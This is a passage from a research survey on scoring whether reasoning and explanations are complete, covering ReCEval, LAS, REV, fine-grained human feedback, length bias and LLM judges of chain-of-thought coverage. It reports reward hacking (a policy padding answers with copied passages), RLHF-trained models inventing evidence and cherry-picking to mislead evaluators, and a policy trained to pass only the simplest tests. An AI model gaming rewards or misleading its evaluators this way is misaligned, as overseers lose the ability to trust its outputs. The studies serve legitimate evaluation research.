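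Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, avoid references altogether. They score each step for correctness and for informativeness, meaning how much easier the step makes it to predict the answer $\hat{a}$:

$$\text{gain}_i = \log p(\hat{a} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_i) - \log p(\hat{a} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}).$$

A chain's score is the lowest score of any of its steps. When Prasad and colleagues used these scores to choose among 20 sampled solutions to grade-school math problems, FLAN-T5-XXL's accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 17.3% for its single default solution.

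However, ReCEval has no score for missing steps, so a chain can skip a step and still score well if its other steps are good. The metric can even encourage omissions. Only 73% of the human-written chains that Prasad and colleagues examined had a positive gain at every step. The rest contained at least one step that didn't make the answer easier to predict on its own. Deleting such a step would usually raise the score, even if a reader needed it to follow the argument.

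ReCEval includes something close to a test for gaps. One of its correctness scores estimates whether the premises stated in a step guarantee its conclusion. "Tokyo is 6,000 miles from New York, so nobody can take a taxi there" should fail, because it doesn't mention the ocean between them. But a lot of sound everyday reasoning would fail too, because the score also penalizes gaps that any reader could fill. ReCEval therefore offers a looser version, which accepts unstated premises if a language model can easily get from the stated ones to the conclusion. A completeness score would have to depend on which gaps the intended reader can fill, rather than which ones a language model can.

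### Helping a model predict the answer

MaRio's consistency reward belongs to another family of metrics, which score a rationale by how much it helps a second model predict the answer. The easiest way to score well is to state the answer. Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) tries to control for this.

A model called the simulator predicts the explained model's answer from the question alone, and then from the question and the explanation together. The difference in accuracy is the explanation's effect. An explanation leaks if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. LAS calculates the average effect separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then gives the two groups equal weight:

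$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{effect}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{effect}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 55%. The effects are 25 and −5 percentage points, so the LAS, their unweighted mean, is 10. The average effect across all 100 explanations would be 19. Weighting the two groups equally matters because most explanations leak. Hase and colleagues estimate that even human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CoS-E.

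A leaking explanation can still get full credit within its group. In one example from Hase and colleagues, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The model's explanation, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", does little more than state the answer, "exhaustion". It got the highest possible score for a single explanation because the simulator predicted the answer only when it had the explanation.

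Hase and colleagues also tried to train models to write explanations that help the simulator, with a penalty for leaking. They used two methods, one of which was unstable. With the other, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, deal with restated answers more directly. They compare the rationale $r$ with a vacuous one, $b$, that merely combines the question and the answer into a statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is the additional help that the real rationale gives in predicting the answer $y$:

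$$\text{REV} = \log p(y \mid r, b) - \log p(y \mid b).$$

A restatement adds nothing to $b$, so it should score about zero. When Chen and colleagues tested such restatements, REV was low, but LAS and an accuracy-based measure similar to MaRio's consistency reward were both quite high.

REV still isn't a good measure of completeness. If the probability of "no" for the taxi question were 0.50 with the vacuous rationale, 0.90 with GPT-3's two facts, and 0.95 with the ocean mentioned as well, REV would be 0.59 without the ocean and 0.64 with it, using natural logarithms. Most of the score comes from making the answer predictable, which a rationale can do without including everything a reader needs.

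REV can also be high for wrong answers if the rationale supports them with new information. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-3 with LaMDA, a language model from Google, on commonsense questions. GPT-3 got 77% right and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's rationales had a slightly higher average REV (0.99 against 0.92). REV also doesn't check whether a rationale is factually correct. *RORA* (2024) is a later metric that builds on the same mathematical framework.

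A rationale may help prediction without explaining much. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) measured how much explanations shorten the description of a dataset's answers, which is equivalent to measuring how predictable they make the answers. One example pairs "A man and a woman are dancing in the crowd" with "A man and woman dance alone", and the human explanation is that being in a crowd means not being alone. Both written explanations and highlighted words made the answers more predictable, but the highlights helped more, so a few marked words can score better on this measure than a sentence that gives the reason.

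### Do the scores agree with people?

Several studies have compared these metrics with human ratings. *e-ViL* (2021) used 3,566 generated explanations of answers about images, the largest such comparison at the time. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) looked at explanations of why a text is implicitly hateful. Prasad and colleagues tested ReCEval and ROSCOE on math solutions and answers to questions about a passage. In the table, 0 means no relationship with the ratings and 1 is the maximum.

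| Automatic score | What people rated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best similarity score in *e-ViL* | Explanations of answers about images | at most 0.29 |
| BLEU (single words) | Informativeness of hate speech explanations | 0.31 |
| BLEURT | Informativeness of hate speech explanations | 0.50 |
| ROSCOE, best group of scores | Overall quality of math solutions | 0.28 |
| ReCEval | Overall quality of math solutions | 0.36 |
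| ReCEval | Overall quality of answers about a passage | 0.22 |

The studies used different correlation measures, so small differences between their results mean little. BLEURT's advantage over BLEU is probably real, since *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) cites an earlier study with the same finding. In *e-ViL*, the metrics agreed least with the ratings on the dataset with the most complex and speculative explanations, where BLEU had no significant correlation with the ratings. The paper suggests that such questions have a larger number of valid explanations, which makes a single reference less useful.

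Golovneva and colleagues report much higher correlations for ROSCOE, above 0.9 on several datasets, when a program had inserted the errors into correct reasoning. Its correlations with human judgments of real model output were mostly moderate. Both sets of figures cover only the type of error that each group of scores detected best, so they don't show how well ROSCOE detects missing steps.

Overall quality and informativeness ratings also don't show whether a metric can detect an omission. The closest thing to a completeness rating comes from Chen and colleagues, who had people rate how much additional information a rationale gave to justify the answer, from "none" to "enough". People rated four types of rationale for 230 questions, and REV put the four types in the same order as people did, but LAS did not. REV's result is encouraging, but agreeing with people on the order of four averages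 is much easier than picking the more complete of two rationales for the same question, as a reward model would have to do.

Human ratings also have problems. LAS didn't correlate well with the crowdworker ratings that Hase and colleagues collected. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. A metric could therefore agree with such ratings partly by favoring explanations that give away the answer.

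Most of these comparisons date from 2020 to 2023, and the models behind the metrics were small by current standards. A larger model would probably be better at matching sentences by meaning and at predicting answers, but it's less clear that it would be better at detecting omissions.

### Why omissions are hard to score

A missing step is harder to detect than a false claim, a repeated phrase or an irrelevant detail, because it isn't in the text for a scorer to find. GPT-3's taxi rationale leaves out the ocean, but its sentences are true, relevant and grammatical, and they would be the same if there were no ocean to mention. To detect the gap, a scorer needs information about what should have been there. For an extract, the rest of the input can provide it, and for ROSCOE's missing-step score, a person provides it by writing a reference.

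A capable language model already has much of the necessary knowledge, but it may use it to fill gaps in an explanation, as an adult reader does. If it knows that the Pacific lies between Tokyo and New York, it will predict "no" whether or not the rationale mentions an ocean, and any score based on that prediction will barely change. To score completeness, the model would have to use its knowledge to work out what the answer depends on and then judge which missing pieces the intended reader could supply.

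## Can human judgments train a reward model for completeness?

People usually know what an answer depends on and what other readers can fill in for themselves. Developers could ask people to mark what a text omits, and train a reward model on those marks. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, a few months before Ramnath and colleagues wrote that completeness had no reliable automated reward. The two papers are consistent because Wu and colleagues scored answers to factual questions, each of which came with Wikipedia passages that contained the relevant facts.

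The questions come from ASQA, a set of factual questions that can be read in more than one way. One example is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Robert Borden held the office until July of that year, when Arthur Meighen took over, so an answer that names only Borden is true but incomplete. It lacks information completeness, because it leaves out a fact rather than a step of reasoning.

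### Marking what is missing

Wu and colleagues first trained T5-Large, the same small model that MaRio used, on 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered about 3,350 other questions, and 15 crowdworkers gave feedback on one answer to each. Wu and colleagues picked these workers from about 70 submissions to a qualifying task.

The workers highlighted anything in the model's answer that was irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, false or impossible to verify. For omissions, they entered the number of each passage sentence that contained missing information and labeled it as a missing answer, major background or minor background. Finally, they rewrote the answer to fix everything they had marked.

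They found 75% of the answers incomplete. Of the passage sentences they marked, 31% contained a missing answer, 42% major background and 27% minor background. Two workers independently checked 300 of the answers and agreed 85% of the time on whether anything was missing. If each had called 75% of the answers incomplete at random, they would have agreed about 63% of the time. Their agreement was therefore roughly 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

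The work took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking four answers by overall quality. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

### Turning marks into pairs

A reward model needs pairs, but the workers had marked only one answer per question, so a program made the comparisons. It matched each clause of a worker's corrected answer to the passage sentence that shared the most wording with it. This produced a set $S$ of passage sentences that a complete answer should draw on. The program then sampled four new answers from the model and matched them to the passages in the same way. An answer that draws on the set $S'$ gets the score

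$$\text{score} = \frac{|S' \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

Suppose the corrected answer about Canada draws on four passage sentences. A new answer that uses three of them scores 0.75 and another that uses only one scores 0.25, so the program labels the first as more complete. The program dropped ties, and 6,821 pairs remained of the roughly 17,000 that four answers per question could have made. Wu and colleagues trained the reward model on the remaining pairs with the usual pairwise loss.

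The annotators thus listed what each answer should contain, and the program compared the answers with those lists. The training labels therefore come from a reference-based metric, with the drawback that Ramnath and colleagues objected to. But once trained, the reward model needs no reference. It takes the question, the passages and the answer as input, so it can score a policy's answers to questions that nobody has annotated.

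The matching worked because the starting model copied so much from the passages. When Wu and colleagues checked 50 matches by hand, over 90% were correct. Answers from a model that paraphrased the facts would be harder to match. Wu and colleagues also didn't use their reward models to score ChatGPT's answers, because reward models trained on T5-Large's output might not transfer.

### Combining three rewards

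Wu and colleagues trained two more reward models on the highlighted errors. One judges the relevance of each clause and the other the factual correctness of each sentence, and both give +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score $c$. Before the KL penalty, the policy earns

$$0.3 \sum_{\text{clauses}} \text{relevance} \;+\; 0.5 \sum_{\text{sentences}} \text{factuality} \;+\; 0.3\,c.$$

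Because these are sums, each additional good sentence increases the total reward. A true and relevant sentence with one clause adds 0.8, plus anything it adds to completeness. The factuality reward in MaRio's experiment did not provide this incentive to add sentences.

The summed rewards don't entirely prevent padding. A true but irrelevant sentence with one clause still adds 0.2 to the total, because it gains 0.5 for being true and loses only 0.3 for the irrelevant clause. A true sentence with two irrelevant clauses would lower the total by 0.1.

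### Did the answers become more complete?

The completeness model picked the more complete answer, as defined by the program's score, in 70.9% of pairs. A reward model trained on the same workers' overall preferences predicted those preferences only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues conclude that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a single type of error. That is probably right, but the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the completeness labels came from a program applying a fixed rule, which should make them easier to predict than human choices.

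Human judgments of the trained policy are the better test. The workers compared its answers with those of three other models on 200 new questions.

| Compared with | Trained policy more complete | Tie | Trained policy less complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| A model trained on overall preferences | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| A model trained on all the human-written answers | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% |

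That is 46 wins and 23 losses against the starting model, a split that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. The improvement is real but modest, since the workers saw no difference in completeness in about two-thirds of cases. The 44 to 34 lead over the model trained on human-written answers could easily be luck, but matching that model is still useful because its training data cost far more to collect.

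### Relevance against completeness

Wu and colleagues also trained policies with one reward removed at a time. In the table, relevance is the share of clauses in which the reward model detected no error, and factuality is the same share for sentences. Completeness is the reward model's average score, which has no natural zero. Length is probably in tokens (words or pieces of words), since the policy could write at most 200 of them.

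| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51% | 74% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 52% | 83% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 25% | 77% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 72% | 64% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 57% | 80% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers. Its completeness score was by far the highest, but only a quarter of its clauses passed the relevance check. This is reward hacking, and the formula behind the training pairs explains it. Using another sentence from the passages can raise an answer's score but never lower it, so an answer that contains all the passages gets a perfect score.

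The completeness reward may not be the only cause, though. Sentences copied from Wikipedia are mostly true, so they earned the factuality reward as well. The last row also shows that the completeness score rose from 0.07 to 0.12 without the completeness reward, so some of the gain didn't depend on it.

With all three rewards in place, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give relevance. Wu and colleagues tried relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which gave average lengths of 75, 99 and 110. One test question was when the French joined the American Revolution. The answer at the highest weight included secret French shipments in 1775 and an alliance in 1778. The answer at the middle weight added that Britain declared war on France in March 1778, and the one at the lowest weight also named the two treaties France signed. Each answer might be complete for some reader, so choosing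 the weight amounts to deciding how much background the reader wants.

Wu and colleagues examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and every one involved background information that the model and the workers had judged differently. The model rarely marked a direct answer to the question as irrelevant. Relevance and completeness conflict largely over background sentences, which help some readers and hinder others.

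Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, used the same feedback to produce a range of policies instead of a single compromise. Their method trains the policy directly on pairs of answers ranked by overall preference, without reinforcement learning. It uses a completeness score to adjust the margin by which the policy must favor the preferred answer. The margin is wider if that answer is also the more complete one and narrower if it is less complete. Repeating the training with different weights gives developers several policies to choose from, using about a third of the computation that reinforcement learning would need.

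### What the passages contributed

The same approach may not work for a rationale. The passages made the annotators' task much easier, because instead of deciding from scratch what an answer should contain, they could search a page or so of text and point to a specific sentence. A program could then check whether an answer used that sentence. GPT-3's taxi rationale has no such passages, and even if a developer supplied them, articles about Tokyo and the Metropolitan Museum wouldn't mention that taxis can't cross an ocean.

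The workers also saw the human-written answer from ASQA. Under their instructions, background counted as missing only if it appeared in both that answer and the passages. Wu and colleagues provided the answer to make their comparison with models trained on such answers fair, and they say annotators wouldn't need it in practice. But the workers had it when they reached 85% agreement, and more than two-thirds of the sentences they marked were background. Without it, they might have agreed less about what to include.

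Summaries are a similar case, since the original text shows what a summary could have included. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers rated summaries of Reddit posts for coverage, or how much of the post's important information each summary contained. Coverage improved more after training than the other qualities they rated, even though the reward model had learned only from overall preferences. A general reward model can evidently learn some of what readers want from completeness when they have the source in front of them.

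A follow-up project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), gave its labelers a stricter definition of coverage, under which a summary should include only important information and omit nothing more important than what it includes. A single rating therefore reflects the tradeoff between completeness and relevance. A short summary can have perfect coverage, and padding lowers the rating. By this standard, GPT-3's taxi rationale does badly if the ocean, which it omits, matters more to the answer than the 6,000 miles it mentions, even if an adult reader doesn't need the ocean explained.

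A reward model needs to learn from the right comparisons, even when it has the source text. Coman, Byrne and colleagues (2025) report that existing reward models, which mostly learn from general preferences, struggle to judge answers based on retrieved documents. They list completeness among the qualities to be judged, along with relevance, conciseness and faithfulness to the documents. They turned question-answering datasets into about 4,000 preference pairs in which support from the documents counts for more than style, and trained new reward models on these pairs. General reward models therefore still had the problem that Wu and colleagues had addressed with marked passages two years earlier.

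### Judging explanations without a source text

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) trained the closest equivalent for rationales, a filter based on human ratings. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each answer, and three crowdworkers judged whether each was acceptable. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday life, and SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,500 rated explanations to predict whether people would accept a new one. The filter then chose the best of the five.

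On CommonsenseQA, all three workers accepted the filter's choice for 59.9% of the questions. Choosing the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability gave 52.0%, and choosing at random gave 30.6%. The highest possible score was 82%, because for the remaining questions none of the five explanations satisfied all three workers. On SNLI, the filter scored 38.7%, compared with 32.0% for GPT-3's most probable explanation. The result was similar when a new group of workers rated the SNLI explanations, so the filter hadn't just learned the preferences of the people whose judgments it was trained on.

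A few thousand yes-or-no ratings can therefore train a useful reward model for explanations. The filter also chose fuller explanations. Workers rated the amount of information in an explanation as not enough (−1), enough (0) or too much (+1). Where the filter replaced GPT-3's default explanation, the average rating rose from −0.2 to 0.0 on SNLI and from −0.1 to 0.2 on CommonsenseQA, where the new explanations gave slightly too much information on average.

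This seems to have been mostly a side effect. Across all the explanations, acceptability had a correlation of only 0.16 with having more information, partly because the best rating for the amount of information is in the middle of the scale. Its correlation with providing any new information was 0.05, and its strongest correlation was with grammar, at 0.31. Adding a missing step would be one of the less obvious ways for a policy to raise its acceptability score.

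The workers also disagreed a lot. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across batches, alpha was between 0.32 and 0.51 for acceptability and between 0.04 and 0.25 for whether an explanation had enough information. Alpha tends to be low when most ratings are the same, and workers judged whether there was enough information only if they had already said that the explanation contained new and relevant information. Even so, these figures are far below the roughly 0.6 among workers who had passages to check.

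Some of the disagreement probably comes from the question, since "enough" depends on what the explanation is for. Wiegreffe and colleagues also had workers rate the human explanations in ECQA, which cover the wrong options as well as the correct one. On average, the workers rated them halfway between "enough" and "too much". But they had seen only the correct option, so the sentences about the wrong options must have looked pointless. Someone trying to choose between the options might have found the same explanations the right length.

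Telling raters who the reader is and what the reader wants to do would remove that source of disagreement. Developers could also replace the general question about information with Wu and colleagues' task and ask raters to write the missing sentence. Raters would have no passages to search, so they would have to come up with that sentence themselves.

### Can people notice a gap?

There is some reason to doubt that human judgments can train a reward model for completeness. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding lower afterward. Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how something works in more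 detail than they do, and they find out only when they try to explain it.

A rater who has this illusion may read an explanation with a missing step and feel that it all makes sense. The rater already felt they understood the subject before reading, so the feeling is weak evidence of what the explanation contains. This is an inference, because the experiments were about people's own knowledge rather than their ratings of other people's texts. It would help explain why readers in Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati's study found so few gaps in short summaries.

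Writing broke the illusion, so it might also make people better raters. They could write out the steps from question to answer before seeing the rationale, then check which of those steps it contains. Wu and colleagues' workers did something similar when they rewrote each answer. Writing out the steps would take longer than making a yes-or-no judgment, and raters would still omit steps that seem too obvious to write down, but readers often don't need those.

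A fuller explanation can help people even if they wouldn't notice the gaps in a shorter one. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people explanations of how a music recommender chose its songs. The explanations varied in completeness (how much of the system they described) and soundness (how accurately they described it). Completeness did more than soundness to help people understand the system correctly, and it made them more likely to think the explanations were worth the effort of reading. But people lost trust in the explanations when soundness was very low. The study is small, but it suggests that adding information doesn't have to put readers off if it helps them understand the system.

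### The preference for longer texts

Raters who can't easily tell whether something is missing may judge by length instead. Longer texts tend to contain more, so this works often enough to become a habit. Length is also a very simple pattern for a reward model to learn.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, longer summaries got higher coverage ratings. To test the reward model, people made small edits that improved a summary, and the reward model scored both versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model gave the improved version the higher score 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. (A table in the paper's appendix lists these figures as 66.0% and 76.2%.) The reward model therefore favored length more strongly than the people whose judgments it was trained to predict.

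A policy can then exploit that preference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a reward model based on votes from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites. The policy trained against it wrote long answers of lower quality.

Researchers can correct for length when they evaluate a policy. For the Reddit summaries, they fitted a regression that predicts people's choices from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate how often people would prefer a model's summaries at equal length. This makes the comparison between models fairer but doesn't change the reward model.

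Developers could change what the reward model learns by training it on pairs of equal length. For example, one version of the taxi rationale could have an added sentence about the Pacific, and the other an equally long sentence about the museum's opening hours. The reward model couldn't use length to predict which version is better, so it would have to learn from the content. In Wu and colleagues' pairs, by contrast, an answer that draws on more passage sentences will usually be longer, so their completeness model could probably have done fairly well by counting words.

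Matching pairs by length also has a drawback, because filling a gap usually takes extra words. A reward model trained only on such pairs gets no examples of when a gap is worth the extra length. Developers would probably want to add some pairs in which the longer text is better because of one necessary step, and others in which it is worse because of one unnecessary step.

### Approval without accuracy

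Length is easy to measure, so it's fairly easy to correct for. It is harder to deal with a policy that learns to make an incomplete argument look convincing. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on human feedback teaches a policy to do this. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The model received a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for its choice.

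The researchers trained the model against two reward models, one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of passage. 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage and were paid more for getting it right.

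| Reward model learned from | Change in how often evaluators accepted the model's answer | Wrong answers accepted: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| General preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The model's answers were hardly more accurate than before, but it argued better for the wrong ones. According to Wen and colleagues, it had learned to invent evidence, make consistent but untrue arguments and pick out only the evidence that supported its answer. The last tactic is an omission. Every line the model quotes may be in the passage, but the evaluator would have to know the rest of the passage to realize that it supports a different answer.

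This makes Wu and colleagues' results look more dependent on their setup. Their workers spent about six minutes on each question, and their reward model took the question, passages and answer as a single input of about 1,000 tokens. Finding a missing fact in a text that short is manageable. Evaluators with three minutes and a passage several times as long had the relevant evidence but could hardly have checked all of it.

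The reward model based on similar arguments partly tests whether better raters would solve the problem, because the people who supplied its training data had no time limit and had been told to do their best. The policy trained on their judgments still became more convincing when it was wrong. However, the evaluators it misled had limited time, and people with more time might not have been misled. Groups of three to five people without a time limit produced the dataset's answer key, which suggests that careful readers can usually find the right answer.

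Expertise doesn't seem to be enough when evaluators have little time. In a second experiment, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had trained the policy to pass only the two simplest tests for each problem, which is roughly what the students checked. After this training, the share of programs that the students misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, even though they had the skills to find the errors.

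Raters of rationales are likely to have the same trouble if developers ask only whether an explanation seems complete. A policy can learn to include the steps that people usually check and omit others. Asking raters to work out the steps themselves first would make their checks harder to predict. Developers could also hire experts, who are more likely to know which steps matter, as mathematicians do when they grade a proof. Both options make each label more expensive, and a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of text that need new labels.

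## Can language models judge whether reasoning is complete?

Developers could avoid collecting new labels by prompting a language model to judge completeness. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a prompt in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They wanted to know whether a person could detect a model's harmful plans by reading its chain of thought, which is possible only if the reasoning is written down.

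### Scoring coverage from 0 to 4

The judge receives a task, a model's chain of thought and its answer, and scores the chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is how easily a person can read and follow it. Coverage is how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. A chain of thought gets full marks for coverage if the person who set the task could follow it to the answer without working out any non-trivial step themselves.

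| Coverage score | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| 4 | All the reasoning needed to reach the answer |
| 3 | Most of it |
| 2 | Some of it, with several important steps missing |
| 1 | Only a few relevant ideas or steps |
| 0 | None of it |

The prompt illustrates the scale with a right triangle whose legs have lengths 3 and 4. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 2, because it doesn't explain where the 25 comes from. Writing out the arithmetic from $3^2+4^2$ scores 3, and also naming the Pythagorean theorem scores 4. The judge writes a justification before giving its scores.

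Any completeness score needs to specify the reader, and this scale does, but the judge still has to guess what that reader would find trivial. Emmons and colleagues point out that the judge's own abilities implicitly determine which steps a text can skip. A 4 would be defensible for GPT-3's taxi rationale, since adults don't need to be told that taxis can't cross the Pacific.

Emmons and colleagues score only hard tasks, because on an easy one the model may not have needed the text to find its answer. They also exclude wrong answers, since a model may write poor reasoning because the task is too hard for it, not because it is hiding anything. They don't penalize length or wrong turns. In one of the prompt's examples, the model solves the triangle correctly, then rejects the result because of an invented "Newton's law of triangles", and its text still scores 4 for coverage.

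These choices suit someone looking for signs of harmful plans, who only needs the reasoning to be there somewhere, but they are less suitable for a reward for rationales. The taxi question would be too easy to include, and a policy could pad its text with little penalty as long as it stayed readable.

The researchers first tested the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a good solution to one chemistry problem, deleting more and more of the derivation by hand. They revised the prompt until the scores matched what they expected, so this test mostly shows that the prompt fits that problem. A larger test used correct solutions to hard questions, many at graduate level. The researchers deleted random paragraphs, a step that another model had identified as important, or the entire text. Average coverage fell with each kind of deletion, while the legibility of what remained often stayed high.

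They then scored the chains of thought of five reasoning models. Average coverage, as a percentage of full marks, was 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 98.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 97.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 96.7% for GPT-OSS 120B and 95.3% for Qwen3 235B. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge changed none of these figures by much more than a point. Some deductions look sensible, such as marking Qwen3 down for claiming to recall intermediate steps from textbooks without explaining them. But scores this high could mean either that the reasoning was nearly complete or that the judge was generous.

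### Deleting most of the middle

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, used the same scale to test judges on solutions with missing steps. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labeled each step of model-written solutions to competition math problems. Every step in the selected solutions was correct and useful. A program then deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps at random.

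The median solution has 13 steps. Its middle, from 30% to 90% of the way through, consists of the 8 steps from $\lceil 0.3 \times 13 \rceil = 4$ to $\lfloor 0.9 \times 13 \rfloor = 11$. At the 70% level, the program deletes $\lceil 0.7 \times 8 \rceil = 6$ of these, so the judge sees the first three steps, two from the middle and the last two.

In the table, the reference column shows the score from GPT-4.1 when it was given the full solution and the deleted steps. The other columns show average scores from judges that were given only the solution without those steps.

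| Middle steps deleted | In a 13-step solution | Reference | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 of 8 | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.75 | 3.90 |
| 30% | 3 of 8 | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.86 |
| 50% | 4 of 8 | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.26 | 3.67 |
| 70% | 6 of 8 | 2.17 | 2.95 | 2.91 | 3.29 |

Even with most of the middle removed, the average score was about 3, which is supposed to mean that most of the reasoning is present. The judges were also poor at telling which solutions were most damaged. Mittal and Arike measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the texts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.33, for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini at the 70% level. At the 10% level, no judge exceeded 0.15.

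Mittal and Arike conclude that judges treat "surface coherence as evidence of completeness". DeepSeek-V3.1, the clearest case, gave full marks to 95% of the solutions at the 10% level. The judges did much better when the researchers replaced a step with an illogical one and asked whether it followed from the previous steps. The judges rejected 83% to 95% of the illogical steps, but also 10% to 30% of the original ones.

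The two studies are compatible. In both, average scores fell when steps were missing, and a judge that detects only some of the gaps will still lower the average over hundreds of texts. A reward model has the harder task of telling which of two particular texts is more complete. Mittal and Arike calculated the correlations separately for each deletion level, so all the solutions in a comparison had lost about the same share of their middle steps, and the judge had to determine which losses mattered more. Pooling the four levels would probably have given a higher correlation, but comparisons within a level are more like those between two texts that the same policy writes for one question.

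A judge that is equally generous to every text would do no harm as a reward, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change which texts the policy learns to prefer, but its scores would be hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 gave solutions with 10% of their middle steps deleted an average of 3.82, or 95.5% of full marks, which is about what Qwen3 scored in the earlier study. The judges, problems and prompts differed, so this isn't evidence that Qwen3 skipped steps, but a score of 95% doesn't rule it out.

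### How fair was the test?

Mittal and Arike acknowledge that their reference scores are a weakness of the study because they come from a model, GPT-4.1, and not from people. GPT-4.1 received a list of the deleted steps, which may have led it to take off marks for steps that any reader could supply. If so, the judges' scores seem too high partly because the reference scores are too low. Random errors in the reference would also lower the correlations. Producing the reference could have given GPT-4.1 an advantage as a judge, but o4-mini's average was closer to the reference at every level.

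The deleted steps may also have been easy to infer. Few readers would miss the line between $2x + 3 = 11$ and $x = 4$, for example. The people who labeled PRM800K had judged that each step moved the solution forward, but such a step can still be obvious. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) provides some support for this objection. Replacing a middle segment of a model's reasoning made the final answer easier for a model to predict, while replacing the beginning or the end made it harder. This result is relevant because Mittal and Arike deleted steps only from the middle of solutions.

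However, steps that seem dispensable can matter to a learner. *Mind the Gap* (2025) deleted steps from the solutions in a math training set and trained models on what was left. The most severe deletions reduced accuracy by up to 28%. This suggests that the deleted steps weren't all redundant, though a human reader might not have needed the same ones.

A benchmark could avoid the problem by checking each deletion. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a way to do this for the wording of math problems. A program deletes a sentence that contains a number, and a language model decides whether anyone could still solve the problem. If not, the sentence counts as essential. A benchmark of solutions could similarly check whether the intended reader could get from the step before the gap to the step after it.

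### Tests from 2026

The judges in C2-Faith were all 2025 models. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with newer models, but later studies have run similar tests.

The most similar study is *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026), which deleted a required step from solutions to grade-school math problems and asked four small open models whether the answer followed. The models accepted between 78% and 99% of these solutions. The largest, a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, objected to 29% of solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a missing step, compared with 2% of intact solutions. Madiraju points out that accepting a solution is reasonable if the reader can infer the missing step, since the prompt didn't ask whether every step was there.

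A judge can make that inference without noticing, even when the gap matters. In a formal logic example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model's proof combined two facts to reach a conclusion but left out the rule connecting them, so the conclusion didn't follow. A formal proof checker rejected the step, but all the language-model judges accepted it. The paper suggests that the judges had supplied the rule themselves. This explanation differs from Mittal and Arike's, since a judge that fills in gaps from its own knowledge may do so however smoothly the text reads. Average scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

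Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes that AI systems write after medical consultations. If a note leaves out what the doctor found during an examination, a reader can't work it out from general knowledge. The judge could compare the note with a transcript of the consultation, so the study tested information completeness with the missing fact always available.

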